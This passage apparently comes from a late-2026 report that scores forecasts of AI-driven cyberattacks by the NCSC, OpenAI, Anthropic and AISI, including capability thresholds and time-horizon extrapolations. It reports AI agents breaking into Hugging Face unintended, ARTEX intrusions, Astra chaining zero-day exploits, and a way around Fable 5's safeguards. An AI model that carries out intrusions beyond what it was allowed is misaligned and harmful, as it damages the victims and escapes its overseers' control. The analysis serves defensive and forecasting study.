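The main judgement is harder to score. At the NCSC's annual conference in April 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025. That figure covers only serious incidents and doesn't show how many involved AI. The NCSC had proposed treating more numerous, complex and damaging attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can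 also increase because of a war or a profitable new criminal method, so anyone using this test would credit AI with changes it did not cause.

The assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and the NCSC warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits. The assessment's glossary defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Nothing of that kind had appeared by January 2026, but ordinary improvements in language models, together with scaffolds that let them run commands, were enough to make the forecast about movement inside networks wrong.

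The 2024 assessment also overestimated how much attackers would need their own data. The NCSC wrote that training AI on good data would remain crucial to using it effectively in cyber operations up to 2025. Both attackers in Anthropic's reports used a general-purpose model that anyone could buy.

### May 2025: vulnerabilities move to the centre

Sixteen months later, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It had previously treated deception as the main benefit to attackers. It also replaced its assumption about breakthroughs with the statement that "technical surprise is likely". It now expected most attackers to use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

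The table gives the evidence on its main testable judgements by the start of December 2026, apart from the one about full automation.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Probability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploits are the most significant development | 80–90% | Mixed |
| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws and increases attacks on unpatched systems | At least 95% | Right |
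| AI improves zero-day discovery and exploitation for skilled attackers who can adapt or build models | 80–90% | Probably right, but the condition looks too narrow |
| AI tools give more attackers the ability to carry out intrusions | 80–90% | Right |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | At most 5% | Has not happened |

The judgement about known flaws came true a year before its deadline, as exploit_agent and the PaperCut attacks showed. The judgement about wider access had also largely come true by then, as the spread of ARTEX showed.

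The evidence for the NCSC's assessment of vulnerability research is mixed. The vulnerabilities AI found in Firefox and OpenSSL support it. But the AI-assisted attacks that the agency reported in the autumn of 2026 mostly relied on weak passwords and poor configuration, so a model's ability to find zero-days made no difference in those cases.

The NCSC's zero-day judgement was about attackers who could adapt a model or build a national one. The criminals whose exploit Google announced in May 2026 probably had help from a model, but nothing published suggests they trained or adapted it. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, doubted that attackers needed such resources. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports ASD's view that cheap models that anyone can download could reproduce many of the discoveries of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

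### "Unlikely to 2027"

The NCSC's best-known judgement of 2025 was that the development of fully automated advanced attacks was unlikely up to 2027. It put this in the body of the text, not among the six key judgements at the front. In the next sentence it wrote, without giving a probability, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". Taken literally, the two sentences conflict, because a 30% chance of full automation, for example, would also mean a 30% chance that skilled attackers would not need to remain in the loop.

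The Brier score at 30% is simple to work out:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.

Using the ends of the range instead of the middle changes these figures only slightly. If the event happens, the penalty is 0.56 at 25% and 0.42 at 35%. It would be 0.68 under the older meaning of "unlikely" that Omand showed, about 17.5%. The NCSC does better than a 50% forecast, which has a penalty of 0.25, only if the event does not happen.

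Whether such an attack happened depends first on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC did not define. The word could describe the method, such as a new exploit or careful evasion of defenders, the target, or a kind of attack that only skilled groups had managed before. The break-in at Hugging Face, an established technology company, could fairly be called advanced. But the NCSC was writing about what attackers would do, and nobody intended that break-in.

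Attackers were behind the ARTEX intrusions, but many of the targets were poorly protected and operators could intervene. The published evidence doesn't show that any of these attacks was both advanced and fully automated.

The 2024 assessment suggests that "to 2027" means the end of that year rather than the start. In it, the NCSC said it was looking two years ahead from January 2024, which is to January 2026, and it used "to 2025" for much of the same period. "To 2025" therefore seems to have included 2025. If the agency used the phrase in the same way the following year, "to 2027" includes 2027, and the forecast has more than a year left.

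| What counts as the event | Score if the period ends as 2027 begins | Score if it ends as 2028 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Any intrusion that AI carries out without human decisions | 0.49, because of Hugging Face | 0.49 |
| The same, but an attacker must have intended it | Disputed; ARTEX may qualify | Open, unless ARTEX qualifies |
| The same, and the method or target must be difficult | 0.09, if December 2026 brings no such case | Open |

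The forecast looks poor only under the loosest definition. Under the strictest, it is nearly right for the shorter period, and it is too early to judge the longer one.

"Development" could also be read to mean that someone only has to build a system capable of such an attack. By the time of iTnews' report, ASD had said that the best models could chain tasks "into an end-to-end autonomous intrusion". The Record reported that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found Mythos Preview able to attack at least small systems with weak defences by itself. On this reading, the dispute is again about what counts as "advanced", since small, weakly defended systems are easy targets.

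### Horne, the patch wave and the forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's public statements became more urgent during 2026, but its explanation of the threat hardly changed. In April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Horne called such models "warning shots" and said organisations needed to act with "10 times urgency". He did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", according to *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026).

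Horne's description of the models fits most of the attacks that followed, but it is a weak reason for reassurance, because an attacker who finds ten times as many ordinary flaws can do much more damage without inventing anything. By 3 November, Horne was drawing the same conclusion. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026) records him telling an audience that long-tolerated vulnerabilities could now be exploited "at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable".

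Horne also argued that the long-term effect could be positive for defenders if suppliers used AI to find flaws in their own products, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. The difficulty is the period before the fixes reach everyone. On 1 May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install as AI exposed flaws that had built up over years. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open-source and commercial products.

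Whitehouse was right about the direction, since vulnerability disclosures had risen by August. But he didn't say when the wave would come or how large it would be, and it had arguably begun before he wrote, with Mozilla's Firefox fixes in April. His warning was more useful as advice to people who install updates than as a prediction.

Horne gave a more testable forecast on 17 June in a lecture at RUSI, a defence research institute. He said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology in Britain's critical national infrastructure, which includes hospitals, electricity and water. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the sentence, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* gives the same probability.

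Other accounts changed the forecast. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, attackers would "likely" do this, and "at scale". In Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, they "will" do it "at scale", with no probability given. If no such attack has happened when the period ends, a forecast of 85%, the middle of "highly likely", would have a Brier score of 0.72. A forecast of 65%, the middle of "likely", would have 0.42, and a forecast of certainty would have 1, the worst possible score. The words "at scale" also make the event harder to achieve, since a single attack on one water company would no longer count.

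The forecast is still unresolved. The Swiss cases of November 2026 make a similar British case more plausible. But the forecast will come true only if attackers use a known flaw in old equipment against a British victim, and the Swiss agency did not say how the attackers got in.

In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC made a different forecast for the same period. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the agency considered a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on British critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028. If an AI agent broke into a power company through an old flaw and then locked its files with ordinary ransomware, the attack would fulfil the June forecast but perhaps not the November one, because the malware itself would contain no AI.

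In his speech that day, Horne also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, so this warning has no official probability. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), that the UK is "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, has no official probability either. Both were meant to persuade managers to spend money, and a range of 80–90% might have persuaded them nearly as well.

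The NCSC has since replaced its 2025 assessment with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. In December it followed with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The 2025 assessment had described AI as an improvement to existing methods, so the phrase "step change" is a marked shift in tone.

### Whether the language was too cautious

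Someone who relied on the word "unlikely" in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment to prepare for 2026 could fairly feel misled after the Hugging Face break-in and the FBI's alert about ARTEX. ASD was also more willing than the NCSC to say what current models could do. The NCSC still treated a skilled human operator as necessary, even though it could draw on classified intelligence and outside experts.

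"Unlikely" sounds more reassuring than the 30% chance it stood for in the assessment. A 30% chance that something with no public precedent would happen within two or three years is a serious warning. If a hospital's engineers gave its backup generator a 30% chance of failing by 2027, the managers would replace it. Many readers take "unlikely" to mean that they can ignore the matter, and the assessment showed the full scale matching words to probabilities only in an image near the top.

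The NCSC made other predictions confidently. Five of the six key judgements in its 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", including the judgements that AI would continue to make parts of intrusions "more effective and efficient" and that poor security would give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. The NCSC was most confident in predictions like these, which could hardly have turned out false because it didn't specify how much or how often. It hedged on the event that people most wanted to know about.

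Its best defence is the warning that technical surprise was likely. The yardstick defines "likely" as 55–75%, which is compatible with a 30% chance of full automation. Suppose the NCSC gave surprise a 65% chance and thought full automation had a 10% chance without one. Then 0.65p + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.30, where p is the probability of full automation after a surprise, so p is about 41%. The agency could therefore consistently have expected a surprise while thinking that full automation would probably not follow.

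But the warning deserves little credit as a forecast, because the NCSC did not say what would count as a surprise. Almost any unexpected advance would have confirmed it, including one that helped only defenders. The NCSC also did not say which of its judgements a surprise would change. PHIA tells analysts to consider what follows if an assumption proves wrong, and the 2024 assessment had done this briefly by naming malware and zero-day exploits. In 2025, the NCSC could similarly have told readers what to watch for by adding that better agents could remove the need for a skilled operator.

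## AI developers' advance warnings about their own models

The NCSC had to judge models that other organisations were building. Developers can test a model weeks or months before anyone else uses it, so they are in the best position to give early warning. They also choose the tests, interpret the results and decide when to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about their own models between October 2025 and September 2026.

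### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them.

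A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI describes two ways this could happen. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria.

| Clause | What the model can do | Nearest milestone |
|---|---|---|
| High, first clause | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Intrusion, but only against defended targets |
| High, second clause | Automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Exploitation, and also discovery if the flaws are new |
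| Critical, first clause | Without human intervention, find zero-days and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Discovery and exploitation, across many difficult targets |
| Critical, second clause | Devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal | Intrusion, with a new method and a difficult target |

A hardened system is one set up to resist attack, for example by installing updates promptly and switching off unused services. OpenAI does not define what counts as "reasonably" hardened. The accountancy firm in the earlier example would probably not qualify, because its file-sharing program was outdated. An AI system that stole the firm's tax records without any human decisions would meet the intrusion milestone but might not show that its model had reached High.

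No clause covers discovery alone, so a model that could find new flaws but not exploit them would not reach High. The levels also differ from the milestones in describing a model's capabilities rather than actual events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the company had designated any model as Critical.

OpenAI separately lists "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them. This is very close to what the intrusion milestone requires, but OpenAI treated it as a subject for research and set no level for it.

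Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework has a "critical capability level" for models that give attackers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. That level concerns help given to people, so it does not correspond to any of the three milestones. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 had no formal threshold for cyber capability.

### From the December warning to a High model

In November 2025, OpenAI described its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected rapid progress to continue. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its main evidence was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max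 scored 76% in November.

The December post also described High differently from the framework. A model could qualify by "meaningfully" assisting with complex, stealthy intrusions, whereas the framework required it to automate operations. The post's other criterion was stricter than the framework's, requiring zero-day exploits that worked remotely against well-defended systems. A model could therefore be High under one description but not the other, so the warning would have been hard to score even if OpenAI had given a date.

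On 5 February 2026, 57 days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this qualification when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported. The designation was a precaution and shows only that OpenAI thought the model might have reached High.

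The decision depended on three kinds of test. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag exercises, but completed more simulated network attacks. The third test, CVE-Bench, measured how consistently a model could find and exploit known flaws in web applications without a description of them. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%, a difference of about three attempts, which could easily be chance.

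That small difference may have mattered, because OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency. The company did not publish the passing score, so outsiders can't tell how close either model came. OpenAI acknowledged that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because its simulated networks had no active defenders.

The results from Irregular, the outside testing company, were less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 75% and 80% for two GPT-5.2 models that OpenAI had not treated as High. It improved on GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks, but solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Irregular used different scaffolds for the old and new models, so the small differences mean little. Its failure on every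 multi-stage challenge is a better reason to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole operations against defended targets.

A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model on which OpenAI used safeguards for High cyber capability, building on those for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Astra and the Critical level

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its Critical threshold. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

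OpenAI responded differently to "cannot rule out" at the two levels. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and applied the full safeguards for that level. In August, it tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, but it did not treat the model as Critical until 25 days later. A Critical designation can require OpenAI to halt development.

The evidence for Astra was much stronger than for GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra clearly did better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days during the test.

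Experts then led trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file, and the other gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. If OpenAI's account is accurate and the experts did none of the technical work, the model met both the discovery and exploitation milestones.

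These results do not fully establish that Astra met the first Critical clause. That clause requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI mentioned only one browser and one operating system when describing its expert trials. The company may have had more evidence that it did not publish. It also loosened its description of autonomy. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI opened its September announcement by saying that Astra could work without a person guiding each step. A model could fit that second description even if someone corrected it several times.

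The published trials also did not go as far as an intrusion, so they give little support to the clause about carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish.

### What people outside could do with the notice

The notice periods below run from each general warning to OpenAI's next designation at that level.

| Warning | Designation | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025: any new model could reach High | 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | 57 days |
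| 7 August 2026: Astra might be Critical | 1 September 2026: Astra declared Critical | 25 days |

Nobody could have known these figures in advance, because neither warning included a date. The first also didn't identify a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it announced the model's High designation, so anyone who waited for that announcement would have had no advance notice.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) pointed out an earlier example of this pattern. OpenAI warned in June 2025 about models that could help with biological weapons, and in July it released a model it rated High in that area. All three warnings therefore came less than two months before the designation. Three cases are few, but they suggest outsiders should treat such a warning as a sign that a designation is near. They are weaker evidence of OpenAI's skill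 at long-range forecasting, because the company was already building the models it warned about.

A hospital could use 25 days to disconnect systems that did not need to be reachable from the internet, require a second login step for administrators, test its backups and install postponed updates. If it installed updates once every 30 days, there would be an 83% chance of an update day falling within the notice period. But updates only fix flaws that vendors already know about, and the danger described in Astra's case was that a model could find new ones. Replacing old medical equipment or dividing a hospital's network into separate sections would usually take far longer than 25 days.

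Official advice also concentrated on familiar measures. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, published after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, told organisations to review their existing security controls and make sure they could detect and contain an attack. Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI's December warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. This advice was sensible whether or not a Critical model existed, so the warnings gave most organisations no new measures to take.

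Some national agencies reacted only after the designation. ThaiCERT, Thailand's incident-response team, issued its alert, *Preparing for Impact* (2026), on 4 September. An organisation that relied on that alert got none of the 25 days' notice.

Software makers could do more if an AI developer let them use the model to look for the flaws themselves. Anthropic tried this in April.

### Anthropic's inflection points and Mythos Preview

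On 3 October 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Building AI for cyber defenders* that it believed AI had reached "an inflection point" in its effect on cybersecurity. It later added, in a passage that OurCrowd reposted, that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

The doubling seems to refer partly to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. With ten attempts at each exercise, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months later, solved 76.5%. A success rate of 76.5% cannot double again, so this increase gives no basis for predicting another doubling in the next six months. A harder test could also have given a very different result.

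The inflection-point statement is also weaker as a forecast than it appears. Anthropic had detected the AI-run espionage campaign in mid-September, more than two weeks before it made the statement, but did not disclose it until November. Readers could easily have thought that the campaign confirmed an earlier prediction.

Anthropic used the phrase "inflection point" again the following April, this time about Mythos Preview, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Because Anthropic used it twice in about six months, the phrase is of little use for identifying when the danger changes most.

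Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to make the model generally available.

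Early access to a model was more useful to software makers than a warning alone, because they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Organizations that only used the software, such as schools and accountancy firms, had to wait for the resulting updates.

### When others would catch up

Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to developers who were not committed to releasing them safely. It gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. On 5 May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said organisations had six to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models matched Mythos, which would be between November 2026 and May 2027. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* gave only the shorter period in its headline.

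Alex Stamos, now at the security company Corridor, gave a shorter estimate. He told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught up. That would have been around October 2026.

OpenAI was the obvious first rival, but accounts differed on how close it was. According to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Altman said in April that OpenAI was getting "similar results" with its own coding model. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

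Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined the results of several cyber tests into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the trend continued, an average leading model would reach Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. A developer that stayed two to three months ahead of the trend would reach it in August or September.

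OpenAI began to suspect in August that Astra was Critical and declared it so on 1 September. This fits the estimate well and makes it likely that a second American company had caught up within five months. OpenAI's evidence did not include a direct comparison of Astra with Mythos Preview, so this isn't proof.

The evidence about open-weight models is less conclusive. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its ability to work as an agent. That comparison was with Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos, and a model that works well as an agent is not necessarily good at hacking. The Australian view that cheap downloadable models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries does not show that they could have made those discoveries first, because a flaw can be easier to find once someone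 has announced it.

The cheap DeepSeek models that most ARTEX users chose were good enough to attack many neglected systems, so attackers did not need to wait for open-weight models to match Mythos Preview. Stamos's estimate may therefore have been right about the danger even if open-weight models had not caught up by October. Amodei's forecast, which requires Chinese models to have equal capabilities, is still unresolved.

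### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI predicted what its models would do, designed many of the tests and decided whether the results met a definition it had written. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, the company's leadership makes it, and a board committee oversees it. Any forecaster who also measured the results and decided what counted would have a similarly good record. Phrases such as "could reach" and "cannot rule out" made the warnings even harder to prove wrong.

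Both companies could also benefit from sounding alarming. OpenAI's December warning promoted Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out. Platformer noted the long-standing complaint that frightening announcements from AI companies are a form of marketing. The article's author disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic.

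Outside tests make it very unlikely that marketing alone explains the warnings. Epoch AI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, and CyberScoop reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trends measured by the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests do not confirm that a model could attack a well-defended organisation, because the institute's simulated networks were small and had no defenders.

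Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described a dispute among security experts, some of whom saw Mythos as a major break and others as an expected step. The tests also help with this dispute, because they put the model seven months ahead of trend, which is a substantial jump but does not put it years beyond its rivals. Epoch AI suggested that some of the disagreement came from people comparing different versions, an early Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April.

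The companies also accepted costs that a purely promotional campaign would not have required. Anthropic gave up selling Mythos Preview to most of its customers. The $100 million in credits probably cost it less than $100 million, because the credits were for its own product. Restricting a model can make people want it more, but it is an expensive way to attract attention when competitors are selling theirs.

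OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. However, the pause followed both the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra, and OpenAI needed to prevent another break-in whatever level it assigned the model. The delay is therefore better evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously than that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

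On 12 June, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1.

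A company that gives something up to act on its own warning probably believes it, though it can still misjudge its model. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing Irregular's unfavourable results alongside its February designation, and for saying plainly that it was acting as a precaution. A stronger check would be for an outside tester to set the pass mark before seeing the model's results, and then publish both.

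## Extrapolating the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave no dates in their warnings, but other researchers have tried to get dates from measurements. They estimate how long a hacking task AI can complete, work out how fast that length has grown, and extend the trend until it reaches a task as long as an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works with the NCSC, publishes one series of these estimates.

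### How researchers measure a time horizon

Researchers estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, in four steps:

1. They collect tasks ranging from a few seconds to many hours, and measure or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person.
2. They run the model on every task and record whether it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
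4. They read off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. METR, which developed the method for software tasks, measured difficulty by how long a task takes a person. The scale is logarithmic, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from 10 to 20.

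Suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. Under the same assumption, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

But that last figure would be a guess. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

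A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. The estimates are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its mostly software-related tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### How fast the horizon has grown

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length at date t is H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D), where H₀ is the horizon at a starting date t₀ and D is the doubling time. The horizon reaches a task length T after D × log₂(T/H₀) has passed since t₀.

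According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute's estimate of D fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate measured the trend from late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two models that appeared in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

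The series uses self-contained exercises, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, which AISI calls narrow tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts their number at 95. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

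The series is weakest at its upper end. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12, and AISI had few measured human times for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Even so, a model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. AISI could therefore show that the newest models had very long horizons, but could not determine how long they were.

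Two other series give similar doubling times. In July 2025, Peters combined five sets of tasks and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every five months. In 2026, Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia, repeated the analysis with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the results, which show faster doubling since 2024.

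| | AISI | Peters | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | About 95 | 552 | 291 |
| **Human times** | Over a third measured, the rest estimated by experts | Mostly estimated, often with AI's help | Study with ten professionals |
| **Limit on the model** | 2.5 million tokens | One attempt, with 15 to 25 tool calls on contest tasks | 2 million tokens |
| **Doubling time** | 8 months, then 4.7 | About 5 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
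| **Horizon** | 16 minutes at 80%, September 2025 | 6 minutes at 50%, mid-2025 | About 3 hours at 50%, early 2026 |

The agreement among the three series is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because all three use METR's method and test many of the same companies' models. Peters also writes, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, that the grants behind his work led to the founding of Lyptus. AISI calculated from METR's results that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which suggests that hacking was improving at about the same rate as programming in general.

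The series differ much more in the length of task that a model could complete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's figure as 3.2 hours, which is 32 times Peters's six minutes. The models behind the two figures came out only eight to ten months apart. If both studies had measured the same thing, the horizon would have doubled every two months or less, far faster than either study found.

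Differences in method probably explain much of this. The only human times Peters based on real data came from the first teams to solve each problem in international hacking contests, and those teams were much faster than ordinary professionals. He estimated the other times, relying more on AI as the tasks got longer. He also limited the AI models he tested to a few steps. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that all his longer tasks came from such contests and planned to add real vulnerabilities and professional time estimates.

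Peters also predicted from his trend that a six-minute horizon could reach "a full week" in a little over five years. His five-month doubling time gives an earlier date. A week of 168 hours is 10.7 doublings away, which would take about four and a half years. If he meant a working week of 40 hours, it would take 3.6 years.

### From 16 minutes to 20 hours

AISI's narrow tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. To complete it, a model must carry out a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

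Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon can serve as a starting point for extrapolation. A 20-hour horizon is 75 times as long, which is about 6.2 doublings. Counting from late September 2025, reaching it would take about 29 months at 4.7 months per doubling, or about 50 months at eight months per doubling. The table gives the dates for this and other lengths.

| Length of task in human working time | Doublings from 16 minutes | Date at 4.7 months | Date at 8 months |
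|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.9 | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| 20 hours | 6.2 | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 40 hours | 7.2 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 160 hours | 9.2 | May 2029 | November 2031 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs. That was almost two years before the earlier of the two extrapolated dates for a 20-hour task. AISI had not predicted either date, and it called its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But anyone who had used the published trend to plan for automated attacks on small networks would have expected them much too late.

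The statistical checks did not indicate that the error could be so large. AISI recalculated the doubling time from before Mythos Preview, leaving out one model at a time, and got values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, AI would become able to complete 20-hour tasks between November 2027 and May 2028.

### Why the extrapolation was too slow

Sonnet 4.5 was a poor starting point for the extrapolation. AISI later described it as below the frontier in hacking ability, so a better model would have had a longer horizon on the same date. Each doubling of the starting horizon makes the forecast date 4.7 months earlier.

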